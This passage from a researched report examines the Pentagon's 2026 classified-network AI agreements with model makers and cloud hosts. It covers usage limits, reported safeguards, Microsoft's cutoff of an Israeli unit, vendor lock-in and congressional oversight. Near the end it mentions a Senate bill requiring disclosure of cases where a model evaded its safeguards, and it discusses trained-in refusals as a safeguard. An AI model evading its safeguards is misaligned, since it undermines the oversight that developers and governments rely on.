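Amazon and Microsoft both train AI models, so they could be on the Pentagon's list as model makers as well as hosts. Neither the companies nor the Pentagon has disclosed whether the May agreements cover those models.

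The announcement's wording is broad enough that it could cover the hosts' own models. The Pentagon says all eight companies will deploy "their capabilities", and GeekWire described the agreements as giving the companies' AI systems access to the classified networks. If the hosts' agreements use the same text that Bloomberg's source described for NVIDIA, they would cover the companies' "models, weights, or other capabilities", which would include Amazon's Nova even if it isn't named.

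Other evidence suggests that the hosts' models weren't the main reason for the agreements. Michael mentioned Microsoft and AWS separately from the "proprietary model companies". The three proprietary models that Cameron Stanley considered suitable for secret and top secret networks were most likely Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, and Microsoft, AWS and Oracle make none of them.

The answer may not matter much in practice for Amazon, because Nova Lite and Titan were in the Secret-East region months before May. The agreement could at most have changed the terms on which the Pentagon used them. There is less evidence about Microsoft, which has announced OpenAI's models and specialized services such as translation for its classified clouds, but not a general-purpose language model of its own.

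| | Microsoft | AWS | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified clouds | Azure Secret and Azure Top Secret | Two secret regions and two top secret regions | National Security Regions, at least three of them with IL6 approval |
| Approvals | IL6; top secret under ICD 503 | IL6; top secret under ICD 503 | IL6; top secret; special access programs |
| Other companies' language models announced for the classified clouds | OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 | Anthropic's Claude; a March 2026 deal to offer OpenAI's models | None named; Oracle says the Pentagon can run "any model" |
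| Its own AI | Translation, speech and image services | Nova Lite and Titan | AI features in business software |
| Pentagon cloud contract | JWCC, since December 2022 | JWCC, since December 2022 | JWCC, since December 2022 |
| Comment on the May agreement | Declined to comment to Bloomberg | "Building AI solutions" | Infrastructure for "any model", without lock-in |
| Does the May agreement cover its own models? | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Covers "Oracle's advanced AI capabilities", which Oracle doesn't define |
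| Separate software deal in 2026 | $9.69 billion for licenses (May) | – | Up to $6.99 billion, mostly for on-premises software (July) |

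## Who can limit military use, and how independent the suppliers are

All eight companies agreed to the standard of "lawful operational use". In earlier talks about GenAI.mil, accepting a similar phrase, "all lawful uses", meant that a company couldn't impose its own restrictions, whether for moral or technical reasons, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*.

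If a model maker found that its model often mistook buses for army trucks in blurred photographs, it could warn the Pentagon but couldn't forbid officers to use the model on such photographs, because relying on a poor tool is usually legal. Semafor reported that Anthropic's leaders were worried about the military using models where they are unreliable.

### How much the law forbids

The law leaves considerable room for both fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of US citizens, the two uses Anthropic wanted to rule out.

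In her July 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Warren wrote that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in warfare. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can change its own directive. Warren asked Hegseth whether he planned to do so.

The law restricts surveillance of Americans more tightly, but it has gaps. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law would still allow mass surveillance through commercial data sets, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals*. For example, companies sell location records from mobile phones, and a language model could help an agency sort through millions of them. Warren wrote that the Pentagon regularly buys large data sets containing Americans' personal data.

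The Pentagon says it doesn't intend to use Claude for autonomous drones or domestic surveillance. According to Advisor Perspectives, Hegseth told Congress the day before the announcement, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Both statements describe current practice and plans, which a later secretary could change without breaking a contract that allows all lawful uses.

In practice, the Pentagon's own lawyers will usually decide whether a doubtful use is lawful. Because the work is classified, a supplier may never learn that the question came up.

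### The reported safeguards

At least some of the companies reportedly received safeguards similar to those Anthropic wanted on drones and surveillance, while still accepting the Pentagon's overall standard. Miami Herald's *Pentagon makes deals with AI companies to expand classified work*, a reprint of a New York Times story, attributes this to people briefed on the negotiations. The story doesn't name the companies or quote the wording of the safeguards.

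Emil Michael partly supported this account on the day of the announcement, when he told CNBC that guardrails were "negotiable" and that the companies had different views on them, according to the Miami Herald. He added that the guardrails had to be consistent with the government's values and restrictions. But the Times also reported that the military wanted every company to accept a single standard and disliked giving contractual guarantees.

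These accounts can all be true because "safeguard" can mean several things. A contract might forbid a lawful use, which would be a real exception to the standard. It might only repeat that the Pentagon will obey the law, as NVIDIA's reported clause on civil liberties does. Or the Pentagon might promise nothing but let the company build protections into the product, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests.

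Only OpenAI's agreement has enough public detail to compare with these possibilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in February that the Pentagon had accepted red lines similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026). In March the company said that the military would not use its technology to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions. But The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* reports that Altman permitted all legal uses and negotiated technical safeguards.

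Critics thought the wording OpenAI published was weak. Warren's letter to the companies (Warren (2026)) quotes Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group that also helped The Intercept obtain the Pentagon's contracts. The group found nothing in the passage on autonomous weapons that "does anything at all to constrain" the Pentagon. Another expert, Jessica Tillipman, thought the government could "drive a truck through" the qualifications on surveillance. Amodei called the contract "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo, though he runs a competitor and was then in his own dispute with the Pentagon.

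Technical safeguards could still have some effect, because a refusal that OpenAI has trained into a model goes wherever the weights go, including onto a network that OpenAI can't see. The Pentagon evidently understood this, since it had proposed the clause on "minimal refusal rates" that OpenAI says it rejected. But such refusals are imprecise, because the model has only the text it is given. A request to match names with addresses looks much the same whether the names belong to foreign soldiers or American protesters.

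The Decoder presumed that the other seven companies had accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but that is hard to reconcile with the broad waiver NVIDIA reportedly gave. More likely, the companies share the general standard and differ in the details. The safeguards the Times's sources described probably combine technical measures with promises to follow existing law, because a firm ban on a lawful use would contradict the standard the Pentagon had fought Anthropic to establish.

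### Whether the cloud agreements matter less

The Times argued that the agreements with the cloud companies were less significant than those that brought ChatGPT and Gemini to classified networks. The argument has three steps:

- Cloud companies only host models that other companies make.
- The Pentagon negotiates limits on a model's use with the company that made it.
- The model makers' agreements therefore "determine precisely how the Pentagon uses AI to fight wars".

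The cloud companies mostly just host models, and their own AI on the classified clouds is fairly modest. But running a model gives a host a kind of control that the maker may lack. Once xAI's weights are inside an isolated region, xAI can't switch Grok off from outside and can only withhold the next version. The host's cleared staff operate the machines and could stop the model the same day.

Anthropic's experience shows how little a maker's objections can change in the short run. The company lost the argument over terms, but the Times reported that intelligence analysts still depended on its models two months after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

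The claim that limits come from the model makers is weaker, because hosts have rules too. In its standard policy for AI services, AWS forbids customers "to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorization or control". This rule is close to one of the two restrictions over which the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, but it may be looser, because an officer who authorizes a drone swarm and then lets the drones choose their targets has arguably complied.

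Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* has a much broader rule, which prohibits using its AI services "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". Read literally, that would rule out using them to plan an air strike. Microsoft presumably doesn't apply the rule that way to the US military, or has separate terms for government customers.

Microsoft has also restricted what customers may do with OpenAI's models, barring police forces worldwide from using its Azure OpenAI Service for real-time facial recognition on body cameras and dashcams, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want police forces using Azure AI for facial recognition*.

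Companies that host AI models can also be more permissive than the companies that make them. In 2023, the Pentagon was reportedly testing OpenAI's models through Microsoft while OpenAI still banned their military use. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarizes the Wired story, which relied on unnamed sources. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the Azure service became available to the US government that year under Microsoft's terms of service, but didn't say when the Pentagon got access. If the report is right, Microsoft's terms governed the Pentagon's use in 2023 despite OpenAI's ban. OpenAI removed its blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024.

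The Pentagon therefore had good reason to seek wider terms from the companies that host AI models as well as those that make them, and Bloomberg reported that it did. AWS's and Microsoft's public policies may no longer apply to the Pentagon's classified work. The May agreements or earlier government contracts may have waived them.

The Times's conclusion about the makers' agreements is too strong even for closed models. A contract can prohibit some uses, but within those limits the Pentagon decides whether to use ChatGPT to summarize reports or suggest targets. Military orders and the design of applications such as Maven determine how much an officer relies on its answers.

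The maker of an open model has almost no control over how the military uses it, especially if it has waived its license terms, as NVIDIA reportedly has. If an agency runs NVIDIA's Nemotron on AWS, only AWS is in a position to object.

Still, the Times was probably right that the cloud agreements changed less. The Pentagon could already buy classified hosting, while the agreements with model makers made it possible to use models that hadn't been available to it on those terms. This is a better reason for the Times's conclusion than the idea that hosts have no influence over how customers use AI.

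### When Microsoft cut off an Israeli unit

A host has withdrawn service from a military customer at least once. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Israel's military was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a review, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit in Israel's defense ministry, including cloud storage and AI services.

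Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, based the decision on Microsoft's standard terms of service, which prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The prohibition covers civilians anywhere, so it is broader than the one Anthropic sought for US citizens.

Microsoft's privacy commitments forbid it from looking at the unit's data, so it examined its own records instead, such as accounts, contracts and emails. It found evidence that supported parts of The Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper had sources with information Microsoft couldn't get. Without those sources, Microsoft might not have started the review that led to the cutoff.

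The decision had limited practical effect. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that it would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military, according to Manila Bulletin's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025). The Israeli military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft wouldn't explain how it would keep the surveillance work from moving to one of them.

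Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, could also use another supplier. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to AWS, according to an extract in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment.

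A similar cutoff at the Pentagon would be harder. Microsoft could at least see how much storage the Israeli ministry was using in an ordinary commercial data center. In a classified region, fewer employees know anything about the customer's work, and describing it to a reporter would be a crime. The Pentagon is also one of Microsoft's most important customers, and its treatment of Anthropic had already shown what it might do to a supplier that insists on limits. There appears to be no public case of a cloud company cutting off the Pentagon over how it used AI.

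### The Pentagon's case for several suppliers

The Pentagon wanted several suppliers partly so that no company could put it in that position. According to DefenseScoop, Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that the Pentagon's one partner on classified networks hadn't wanted to work with it the way the Pentagon wanted. An official told the Times that the new agreements would help prevent "vendor lock", in which a customer can't leave a supplier without great cost or delay.

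Using several models also has benefits unrelated to usage limits. Models improve at different times and have different strengths. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that people who can compare several models' answers learn faster that AI systems differ in accuracy and speed. That could make them less prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgment.

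Warren, a sharp critic of the Pentagon on AI, also worries about vendor lock-in. She backed a bill that would have the Pentagon award AI and cloud contracts competitively, favor systems that work together and consider using several clouds, according to Senator Warren's office (2025).

But having several suppliers also weakens any limits that one of them sets, because the Pentagon can turn to another that allows what the first refuses. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department did not want to depend on any single company "or set of limitations". The Times reported that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to give up its reservations. In her letter to Hegseth, Warren accused the Pentagon of using its talks with other suppliers to put pressure on Anthropic.

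### Counting the suppliers

The eight companies with agreements aren't all interchangeable, because a model maker can't replace a host. Five make models: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA and Reflection. Four are hosts: Microsoft, AWS, Oracle and Google, which does both.

If Google withdrew, the Pentagon would lose both a model and a host. This is plausible, since hundreds of Google employees urged the company that week to refuse classified work, arguing that harmful uses could happen without their knowledge.

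On May 1, Reflection had not released a model and OpenAI's tools weren't yet running on classified networks, so the Pentagon had fewer models to choose from than the list suggested. The Times reported "growing pains and technical problems" in the move from Claude to ChatGPT and Gemini.

According to Palantir's Shyam Sankar, by October the Pentagon was using proprietary models from three companies as well as open models. This is an improvement on relying on Claude alone, because if OpenAI refused to allow a particular use, the Pentagon could probably move much of the work to Grok or Gemini.

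Lock-in depends on how hard it is to switch suppliers as well as on how many there are. The move away from Claude took more than six months, which was fast for the Pentagon but would be slow in the middle of a war. Some of that time probably went to rewriting instructions and retesting applications, and having more suppliers doesn't shorten either task.

The Pentagon can also depend on companies that aren't on the list. If Palantir withdrew, having three models to choose from would not replace Maven.

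### NVIDIA and Reflection

NVIDIA and Reflection, the two suppliers of open models, have financial ties. NVIDIA put about $800 million into Reflection's $2 billion funding round in 2025, which valued the startup at $8 billion, according to *Nvidia leads $2 billion round for Reflection AI* from the news aggregator Particle News. If those figures are right and the valuation included the new money, NVIDIA got about a tenth of the company. By April 2026 Reflection was worth $25 billion, according to its chief executive, Misha Laskin.

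A stake of that size wouldn't normally let NVIDIA decide which customers Reflection serves. But Reflection also needs NVIDIA's chips, and it gets many of them through SpaceX, another company on the Pentagon's list. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the startup signed a $6.3 billion deal in June to use NVIDIA chips at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center. It added a $1 billion deal with another cloud provider, Nebius, in July.

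Reflection is therefore a customer of SpaceX and competes with both SpaceX and NVIDIA in AI models. A dispute with either company could delay Reflection's next model but wouldn't affect weights the Pentagon had already downloaded.

Reflection unveiled its first model, Beam, on October 5 and released the weights for download on October 16, according to FutureSearch's *Reflection AI forecast*. The company described Beam as a "workhorse" for businesses, the public sector and developers. In Reflection's own tests, Beam scored about as well as GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai had already replaced with a newer version in August. Reflection designed Beam to perform well on coding and agent tasks at a lower cost than many competitors, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia-Backed Reflection Unveils Open AI Model, Taking on China* (2026).

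Reflection also claims that Beam is three to four times more efficient than other open models from Western companies, including NVIDIA's Nemotron. If so, the Pentagon has gained a useful second open model, and NVIDIA has helped pay for a competitor to Nemotron. No public evidence yet shows that anyone has installed Beam on a classified network. The Pentagon made its May agreement with Reflection before the product existed, which would make sense if it mainly wanted to settle the terms of use early.

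### The shared reliance on NVIDIA's chips

Most of the suppliers also rely on NVIDIA's chips, though Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and could run some models without NVIDIA.

This dependence is less immediate than dependence on a single model maker. NVIDIA can't quickly impose usage terms on a data center by threatening to stop selling it chips, because the installed chips would keep working. A shortage would mainly delay new capacity. The greater danger is a security flaw in the chips or in the software that runs on them, which could affect Grok, Nemotron and Beam at the same time. Signing up more model makers would not reduce that risk.

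### Warren's letters

In two letters dated July 6, 2026, Warren asked for most of the information that would settle these questions. She sent one to Hegseth and the other to the heads of the seven companies other than OpenAI. She had already written to OpenAI in March.

She asked each of the seven companies for its signed agreement and a list of the products or services it provides for classified systems. She also asked each company how much of the queries and answers its cleared staff can see, whether its safety researchers have a say before the Pentagon uses the technology or hear about it only afterward, and whether it can stop a particular use that crosses a red line.

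The answer to that last question would vary greatly by supplier. SpaceX might have such a right in its contract but no way of learning when to use it. NVIDIA has given up the right altogether, if Bloomberg's source is correct. A host such as Oracle might be able to shut down a system without knowing what the customer was doing with it.

Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language that it hadn't offered Anthropic. A full answer would show whether the safeguards in the Times's story exist. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which hadn't released a model. She asked whether officials had been in contact with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives about the award, but presented no evidence that they had.

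Senator Warren set a deadline of July 20, and her office's *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026) called on the companies to publish their contracts in full. Neither the Pentagon nor any of the seven companies appears to have published a reply by early December, though they may have answered her privately.

Other senators had already written to AI companies in March, asking what human oversight their agreements required and whether the companies would have to notify Congress if the Pentagon used their products unlawfully, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

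A bill from October would require some disclosure, mostly by suppliers to the Pentagon. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the proposal by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights, report thefts of weights within 72 hours and disclose cases in which a model evaded its safeguards.

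SpaceX might fall under the bill through xAI's 2025 contract, if the contract's $200 million ceiling counts as its value. It's harder to tell whether the bill would cover NVIDIA, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle, because the value of their May agreements isn't public. The reporting rules that Vincent describes would help the Pentagon watch its suppliers but wouldn't help the suppliers find out how the Pentagon uses their AI.
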